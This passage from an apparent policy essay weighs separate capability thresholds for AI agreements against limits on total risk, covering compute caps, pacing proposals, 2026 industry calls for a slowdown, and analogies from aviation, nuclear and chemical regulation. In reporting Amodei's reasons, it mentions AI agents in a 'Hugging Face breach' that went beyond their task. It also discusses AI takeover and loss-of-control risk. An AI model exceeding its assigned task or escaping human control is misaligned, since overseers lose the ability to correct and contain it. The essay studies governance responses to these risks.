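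Early failure seems to cause most of this gap. In the first set of ten rounds, players facing a rising threshold earned no more at thresholds of 50 and 60 than players facing a constant 55, while those facing a falling threshold earned much less. The benefit of a rising threshold shrank as players gained experience, and by the third set it had slightly reversed. A failed attempt at an ambitious AI treaty could therefore make it harder to agree on a more modest one afterward.

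However, negotiators don't control the order in which AI's dangers arrive. Shared tests and incident reports would be easy first steps, and a later agreement could restrict access to the most capable models. But if negotiators first need to limit automated AI research, which would be harder, they may have no time to practise on easier agreements.

### Domains without a line

The simplest objection to separate targets is that they leave companies free to do as they like in any domain without one. OpenAI, for example, has had no persuasion threshold since April 2025. A general model also keeps improving in such domains while companies add safeguards elsewhere, so restricting its cyber skills does not limit its ability to persuade.

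A shared list of domains would close some of these gaps. The EU Code's list includes manipulation and cyber offence, and it applies to every company that signs the safety chapter, whether or not the company's own policy mentions those domains. Signatories must also look for further risks, but they can't easily test for a danger that nobody has described.

An agreement can also cover a domain that has no usable threshold yet, such as biology, where the evidence is still too limited. It could commit the parties to fund a large laboratory trial with current models and set a threshold by a fixed date. Until then, it could require precautions based on the most worrying plausible results.

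Links between domains cause a different kind of gap. If passing the cyber danger point also brings the autonomy danger point closer, a committee that considers only the damage from cyberattacks will set the cyber limit too high. Separate limits can still work, but only if the people who set them consider all the domains together.

### Harm that stays below every line

Each domain can be within its limit while the total risk is far too high. In the worked example, suppose an agreement requires action in a domain once its expected harm reaches 9 units. At a capability of 50, no domain contributes more than 8.9 units, so the agreement would require nothing, although the total is 22.2. Lower limits would help, but negotiators would have to decide how large a total they could accept to know how low to set them.

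The same thing can happen within one domain. In the cybercrime estimate, AI adds $19.2 billion a year in losses from stolen passwords, spread across about 1.9 million successful attacks costing $10,000 each. No single attack comes near the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB-53 and New York's similar RAISE Act.

Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk raises a deeper problem for agreements that target each danger separately. She contrasts it with decisive risk, in which one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a highly capable AI system, causes the catastrophe. In the accumulative case, AI gradually spreads manipulation, weakens computer security, expands surveillance and disrupts the economy. Each problem seems manageable, but together they leave institutions too weak to survive a shock they could once have absorbed.

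The case for accumulative risk rests mainly on an argument and an imagined scenario, since nobody has measured such a process for AI. Whether damage builds up also depends on how fast societies recover. Suppose AI causes 10 units of damage a year and society collapses at 70. If people repair a fifth of the outstanding damage each year, the total never exceeds 50. If they repair only a tenth, it heads towards 100 and passes 70 in the twelfth year. The yearly damage is the same in both cases, so a threshold based on yearly damage wouldn't show which society will collapse.

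Domain lines can deal with part of this. If repeated attacks leave hospitals and banks weaker, the danger points drop, and regular reviews could lower the lines to match. But surveillance and economic disruption fall outside the four domains, so they would need other laws, such as those on privacy and employment.

### Several levels in one domain

Agreements could also catch harm that a single line misses by setting several lines for the same danger. In the worked example, biology could have lines at 50, 60 and 70, where the chance of having passed the danger point is 16%, 50% and 84%. Crossing the first might require closer monitoring, the second restricted access, and the third a halt to release. Safeguards would then tighten as expected harm rose, without anyone having to know where the danger point was.

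An experiment in *Simultaneous and sequential contributions to step-level public goods* (Normann and Rau, 2014) suggests that an extra level can backfire. In it, 160 students in Frankfurt played in pairs, changing partners at random each round. Each player had €10, and if a pair contributed at least €12 in total, both players received €10. Some pairs also had a second level, at €18, which paid each player another €5. Money contributed beyond the last level a pair had reached was wasted.

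The second step led players to contribute more, but pairs were no more likely to earn the reward, and players ended up with less money. The payoffs made the second step hard to sustain. If both players pay €9, each finishes with €16. But a player who expects a partner to pay €9 can pay only €3, still reach the first step and finish with €17, leaving the partner with €11. Matching the partner's €9 would be the better choice only if the second step were worth more than €6 to each player.

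Of the experiments with several targets, this one is closest to a domain with graded levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. It suggests that each level needs a penalty large enough to make that level worth respecting by itself. Graded AI levels might work better than the levels in the game, for two reasons. First, the second step in the game was worth half as much as the first, whereas a higher level of AI capability probably brings greater harm. Second, when total risk rises smoothly, restraint that falls short of the next level still reduces expected harm.

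Normann and Rau also found that pairs did better when the second player could see how much the first had paid. Second players often punished partners who had paid less than half of the threshold, even though they lost the reward too. A leading AI company that publicly accepted a limit before its rivals might similarly persuade them to follow, if they thought it was taking on a fair share.

### When companies move their own lines

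A company that sets its own thresholds can change them when a model gets close. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and Anthropic dropped its unfinished cyber category and later updated two other thresholds. These changes don't prove that either company was trying to avoid a particular threshold. OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra Critical even though it was already rewriting its framework. But outsiders have little way to tell whether a company changed a threshold to correct it or to avoid crossing it.

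Competition makes the problem worse. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a weaker or vaguer threshold, the others face pressure to match it. Companies recognise that they depend on each other. Google DeepMind, for example, says in its framework that its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

A common minimum standard, like the one Anterola and colleagues propose for cybersecurity, would limit how far any company could lower its own. It would include a shared way of measuring, so an outside auditor could test every company's models in the same way. At first, the only consequence of the auditor's findings would be publicity. Anterola and colleagues treat enforcement as a later step, which would need a body with the power to inspect and punish companies.

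Outside auditors can establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but not whether the threshold is in the right place. Thresholds also sometimes need to change. If a large trial showed that current models gave novices no help in the laboratory, keeping a strict biology threshold based on older fears would be wasteful. If open-weight models made attacks easier to organise, the cybersecurity threshold might need to be lower.

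An agreement could allow honest changes to thresholds by requiring companies to publish the evidence for each change, get an independent body to approve it, and apply any looser threshold only to models whose training had not yet begun. A company could then correct a mistaken threshold, but not to accommodate a model it had already paid to train. The body would have to be independent of the whole industry, since all the companies might want the same threshold raised at the same time.

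## Should agreements limit the total risk instead?

An agreement could close some of the gaps between domain thresholds by limiting total risk. It could restrict something that increases risk in every domain, such as the computing power used for training or the pace of development. Alternatively, it could set a risk budget, a cap on total risk that negotiators divide among the sources of that risk.

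Inspectors can check a limit on a common driver fairly easily, but such a limit restricts harmless work as well as dangerous work. A risk budget targets the harm itself, so it requires a risk estimate for every domain, and most of those estimates are poor.

### Capping computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute tends to improve a model in many areas at once, so a cap on compute would hold back capabilities in all four domains. Inspectors could work out the compute from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, without having to judge whether the model was dangerous. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations.

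The European Union's AI Act uses that figure, though not as a cap. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the model's developer takes on extra duties. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code of Practice, warned in 2025 that this threshold was becoming outdated. It covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but estimates suggested it would cover hundreds within a few years. The drafters had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would face the extra duties.

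A fixed cap would also become looser as training methods improved. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year. After two years, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would allow models as capable as those that take 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train today. Negotiators would have to lower the cap at the same rate to hold capability steady. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model reason for longer, which a cap on training doesn't cover.

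### Limiting the pace

Other proposals would slow the whole field without setting a final limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide. The group, which models AI progress, describes its four options for pacing as tentative.

| Rule | What auditors would check | A main weakness |
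|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause, with all computing power going to outside customers of existing models | That no training is under way | Companies could prepare training data in advance, and people could still make models more efficient |
| At least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How each company divides its computing power | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are less capable |
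| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models a company's researchers use, and for what | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| A cap on each company's risk, such as a 1% chance per month of human extinction or permanent loss of control | Estimates from independent risk assessors | The estimates are subjective and open to pressure |

The second rule requires companies to publish their safety research because auditors would struggle to tell it from work that makes models more capable, and much research does both. A company would then gain little by using its safety share to improve its models, because it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the benefit. The rule leaves 5% of computing power for improving capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that useful findings from the safety research would improve capabilities about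 as much as another 5% would.

Limits of this kind also slow progress where domain thresholds don't apply: in persuasion, for which OpenAI has no threshold, and in dangers nobody has thought to list. The nine-month rule directly affects automated AI research, the link most likely to bring several danger points closer together. The rule has its largest effect if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, so people who doubt that this will happen would expect it to be a small burden.

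But slower progress alone doesn't lower the total risk curve, so the benefit depends on how people use the time. In the earlier four-domain example, if better defences raised every danger point by 10 during the delay, expected harm at a capability of 60 would fall from 45.5 units to 22.2.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that the company called for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause development of new frontier models.

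On 28 July, workers at the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

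Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, as the cooperation experiments did. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had gone beyond their task. He thought that more powerful agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.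 He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their models safer.

His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, with access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He expects some of this coordination to need government support because it would be legally difficult. The last step is a global agreement, though he also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that China doesn't overtake the US and its allies during a slowdown.

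Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed with the call. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. Amodei's conditions on chips make that reaction easy to understand. Anthropic could also have had a commercial reason to support a slowdown, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a slowdown would help a leading company keep its place.

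Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for AI legislation and the steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents his five elements as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws. Mowshowitz doubts that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

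### How other industries divide a total

Aircraft regulators first set a limit on total risk, then use it to set limits for individual failures. In the historical record behind their guidance, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators therefore decided that all catastrophic system failures combined should happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours.

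Nobody can tell whether a design meets that limit until engineers have analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed, arbitrarily, that about 100 different failures could be catastrophic, and divided the total equally among them. This allows each failure once in a billion flight hours, a limit that the people designing the brakes can work to without knowing anything about the autopilot. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, lists the same one-in-a-billion figure among the US regulator's limits.

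The division works only if the list of failures is roughly complete. If an aircraft had 300 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at its limit, the total would be three times what the regulators wanted. This problem would be worse for an AI risk budget, because new abilities keep appearing. Negotiators could reserve part of the budget for dangers not yet on the list.

Nuclear regulators set more than one limit for the same plant. Behrens and Özcan report that US operators must keep the chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. For a plant exactly at both limits, at most one in a hundred core accidents could lead to a large release. The operator can't offset a weak containment building by showing that core damage is unlikely.

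Both limits apply to a single reactor, so they don't limit the total risk for a country or the world. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the world would have one such accident every 25 years on average. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI, noting that discussion usually concerns one company's practices, although society bears the combined risk from all companies.

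Risks at the AI Futures Project's 1% limit would add up quickly. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 42%. The group doesn't regard 1% as safe and calls the threshold "enormously high". In its illustration, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the US acting alone could lower that to about 40% at best while staying ahead of China.

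### Small doses that add up

Toxicologists have direct evidence that separate limits can fail. In *Something from "nothing"* (2002), Silva and colleagues mixed eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen and tested them on yeast modified to respond to it. The mixture had a substantial effect, even though each chemical was well below the concentration at which it had any observable effect by itself.

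Adding up the eight separate effects greatly underestimated the result. A method called concentration addition predicted it very well, because it adds doses rather than effects. If the chemicals act in the same way, each works like a diluted version of the others. Eight chemicals, each at a quarter of its no-effect level, are then equivalent to one chemical at twice that level.

Regulators can guard against this with a hazard index. For each chemical, they divide the amount people are exposed to by the amount considered safe, and add up the fractions. Eight chemicals, each at a quarter of its safe level, give an index of 2. Since this is above 1, regulators need to look more closely at the mixture or reduce exposure to it, even though every chemical is well within its own limit.

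The same calculation would have revealed the gap in the earlier example of domain limits, where no domain had reached its limit of 9 units at a capability of 50. Dividing each domain's harm by 9 and adding the results gives an index of about 2.5.

The method for chemical mixtures applies only partly to AI risk. Kortenkamp's review of mixture experiments, *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails*, found good evidence for adding doses when the chemicals belong to the same category, such as those that imitate oestrogen. Repeated cyberattacks on the same hospitals might combine in this way, with each leaving staff less able to cope with the next. A pandemic and a manipulated election have much less in common. Their expected harms still add up, but an index of 1 would then mark the total risk people had chosen to accept, and passing it would not set off any particular change in the world.

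A hazard index still has to compare dollars with deaths, because its limits imply an exchange rate. If the limits are $10 billion a year for cybersecurity and 1,000 expected deaths a year for biology, one expected death counts the same as $10 million. Negotiators might still find it easier to agree on two limits than on a dollar value for a life.

### The overall judgement in the EU Code

The European Union already has a rule about total risk. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must decide whether "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" from a model are acceptable. They must explain how they reach both judgements and include a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, they may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until they have reduced the risks.

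For the four listed risks, the Code requires each company to define measurable levels of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached yet. It has no such requirement for the overall risk, and no number or formula for combining the separate risks. A company may express its estimates as percentages and euros, or as "moderate" or "critical". Two companies could therefore assess identical models and reach opposite conclusions about the total risk.

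The Code also applies to the risk from each model individually. If ten companies each release a model with an acceptable overall risk, nobody has to check whether the combined risk from all ten is acceptable. The EU's AI Office would be well placed to check, since companies must send it a risk report for each model they put on the European market.

### Where to spend the next unit of restraint

Once negotiators have a total, they have to decide where to reduce it. Suppose they have a fixed amount of restraint to divide between biology and autonomy. If one more unit would remove more expected harm in biology than the last unit removes in autonomy, they can lower the total by moving a unit from autonomy to biology. They should keep moving units until the next one would remove the same amount of expected harm in either domain.

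In symbols, let hᵢ(xᵢ) be the expected harm that remains in domain i after xᵢ units of restraint. The best division satisfies:

−hᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ

for every domain that receives any restraint. The left side is the harm that the next unit would remove, and λ is a single number for all of them. A domain whose first unit would remove less than λ gets nothing.

In the four-domain example at a capability of 60, suppose one unit of restraint is enough safeguards to remove one point of usable capability in one domain. Biology is at the best guess for its danger point, so the first unit there removes about 1.6 units of harm. Autonomy is probably 10 points below its danger point, so the first unit there removes about 0.9. Putting ten units into biology removes 13.7 units of harm, compared with 11.5 if they are split equally and 6.2 if they all go to autonomy.

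After ten units, biology is far enough from its danger point that the next unit would do almost as much good in autonomy. The best way to divide 20 units is about 14 for biology and 6 for autonomy.

Costs matter too, because some kinds of restraint are more expensive than others. If a unit of restraint cost twice as much in biology, the first unit there would remove only 0.8 units of harm for the price of one unit in autonomy, so autonomy would come first. Caputo and colleagues describe a risk budget that works on this principle. Each safeguard has an estimated price and effect, and companies choose any combination that keeps the remaining risk acceptable. This rewards anyone who invents a cheaper safeguard. But regulators might do better to require particular safeguards while the estimates are poor, or if they don't trust companies to weigh cost against risk.

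The rule can mislead when AI is far past a danger point. In the example, cybersecurity's danger point is probably at 40. If capability is at 60, the first unit of restraint in cybersecurity removes only about 0.03 units of harm, because attackers would still have more ability than they need, but twenty units of restraint would remove 4.9 units of harm. Negotiators who compared only single steps might ignore a domain where a large effort would help, so they should compare whole programmes too.

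A total limit still requires estimating the danger in each domain. If biology's danger point were at 70 instead of 60, the first unit of restraint would remove about 0.9 units of harm in either domain, and restraint in biology would lose its advantage. Current evidence can't rule out an error of that size.

British nuclear regulation shows that a country can do much to limit risk without calculating a precise total. According to Behrens and Özcan, regulators rely mainly on requiring operators to reduce risks as far as is feasible. An operator that wants to stop making improvements has to show that the next one would cost far too much for the safety it would add. This requires estimating the effect of one more improvement, which is often easier than estimating all the risk that remains.

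### What a limit on the total would cost

A general limit also slows down medicine, science and ordinary business software. In the example, one point of general restraint at a capability of 60 removes about 2.7 units of harm across the four domains, compared with 1.6 for a point in biology alone. The general limit is therefore better only if its downsides are less than about 1.7 times as large as those of the biology limit. They could easily be larger than that. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and a general slowdown might delay those cures.

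Supporters of pacing reply that people would keep the models they already have. Under the 70% rule, companies would have to devote most of their computing power to serving customers. People would then get better models later, which is a real loss but a smaller one than losing AI altogether. Caputo and colleagues think researchers can't yet measure the benefits well enough to weigh them against the risks, so nobody can say whether the actual loss is above or below the break-even point.

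Some total limits are easier to verify than others. An auditor can count chips and check how a company divides its computing power, but a 1% chance of catastrophe can only be estimated. The AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several independent assessors, and it acknowledges that companies would press them to find low risks. It also warns that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a compute rule that applied equally to everyone.

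The same group still considers a well-run risk cap the best option in principle. Unlike a compute rule, which applies equally to careful and reckless companies, a risk cap rewards a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaves. But a risk cap that covers only the next month might do little to encourage research that takes years to produce results.

A single total can also hide a dangerous domain. Under a cap of 15 units, a company could cut its cyber risk by 5 units and let its biological risk rise by 5. The total would stay the same, but there would be fewer recoverable losses and a greater chance of a pandemic. Drawing on nuclear regulation, an agreement could set a separate limit on the worst outcomes. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests several risk thresholds, for outcomes ranging from catastrophe to extinction.

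### A total limit with domain triggers

Most of these weaknesses are smaller if an agreement uses both kinds of limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds for their decisions. A rough risk estimate does less damage this way, because an error in it would put a threshold somewhat too high or too low but still leave auditors with a definite test to apply.

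*Coordinated Pausing*, a forerunner of combined designs, proposed tying pauses in development to tests for dangerous capabilities, unlike earlier calls for a general moratorium. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Suppose an agreement for the four-domain example limits total expected harm to 15 units. It also requires safeguards in any domain whose expected harm would otherwise reach 4 units. The total limit is still necessary, because four domains just below 4 units each would add up to almost 16. The table shows how far AI could advance before total expected harm reached the limit.

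| Effect of the safeguards in each triggered domain | Highest whole-number capability within the total limit |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 45 |
| Remove half of the harm | 52 |
| Remove three-quarters of the harm | 65 |

Better safeguards would let companies build more capable models, so companies would have equally strong reasons to improve their safeguards and to exaggerate how well they worked. Independent testers would need to attack the safeguards, and the agreement could count only the reduction in risk that they confirmed.

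Because officials couldn't measure expected harm directly, they would translate the 15 units into something auditors can check, such as a test score or a limit on computing power, and revise it on a fixed schedule as the evidence changed. A pacing rule could keep each new model close enough to the last for testers to examine it before development continued. Without such a rule, a single jump from 50 to 70 could add more than three times the whole budget before safeguards.

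Both limits would apply, so a model could go ahead only if it passed every domain test and the total was within the limit. Someone would also have to choose the 15-unit limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make that choice, and Caputo and colleagues want governments to make it after public debate.
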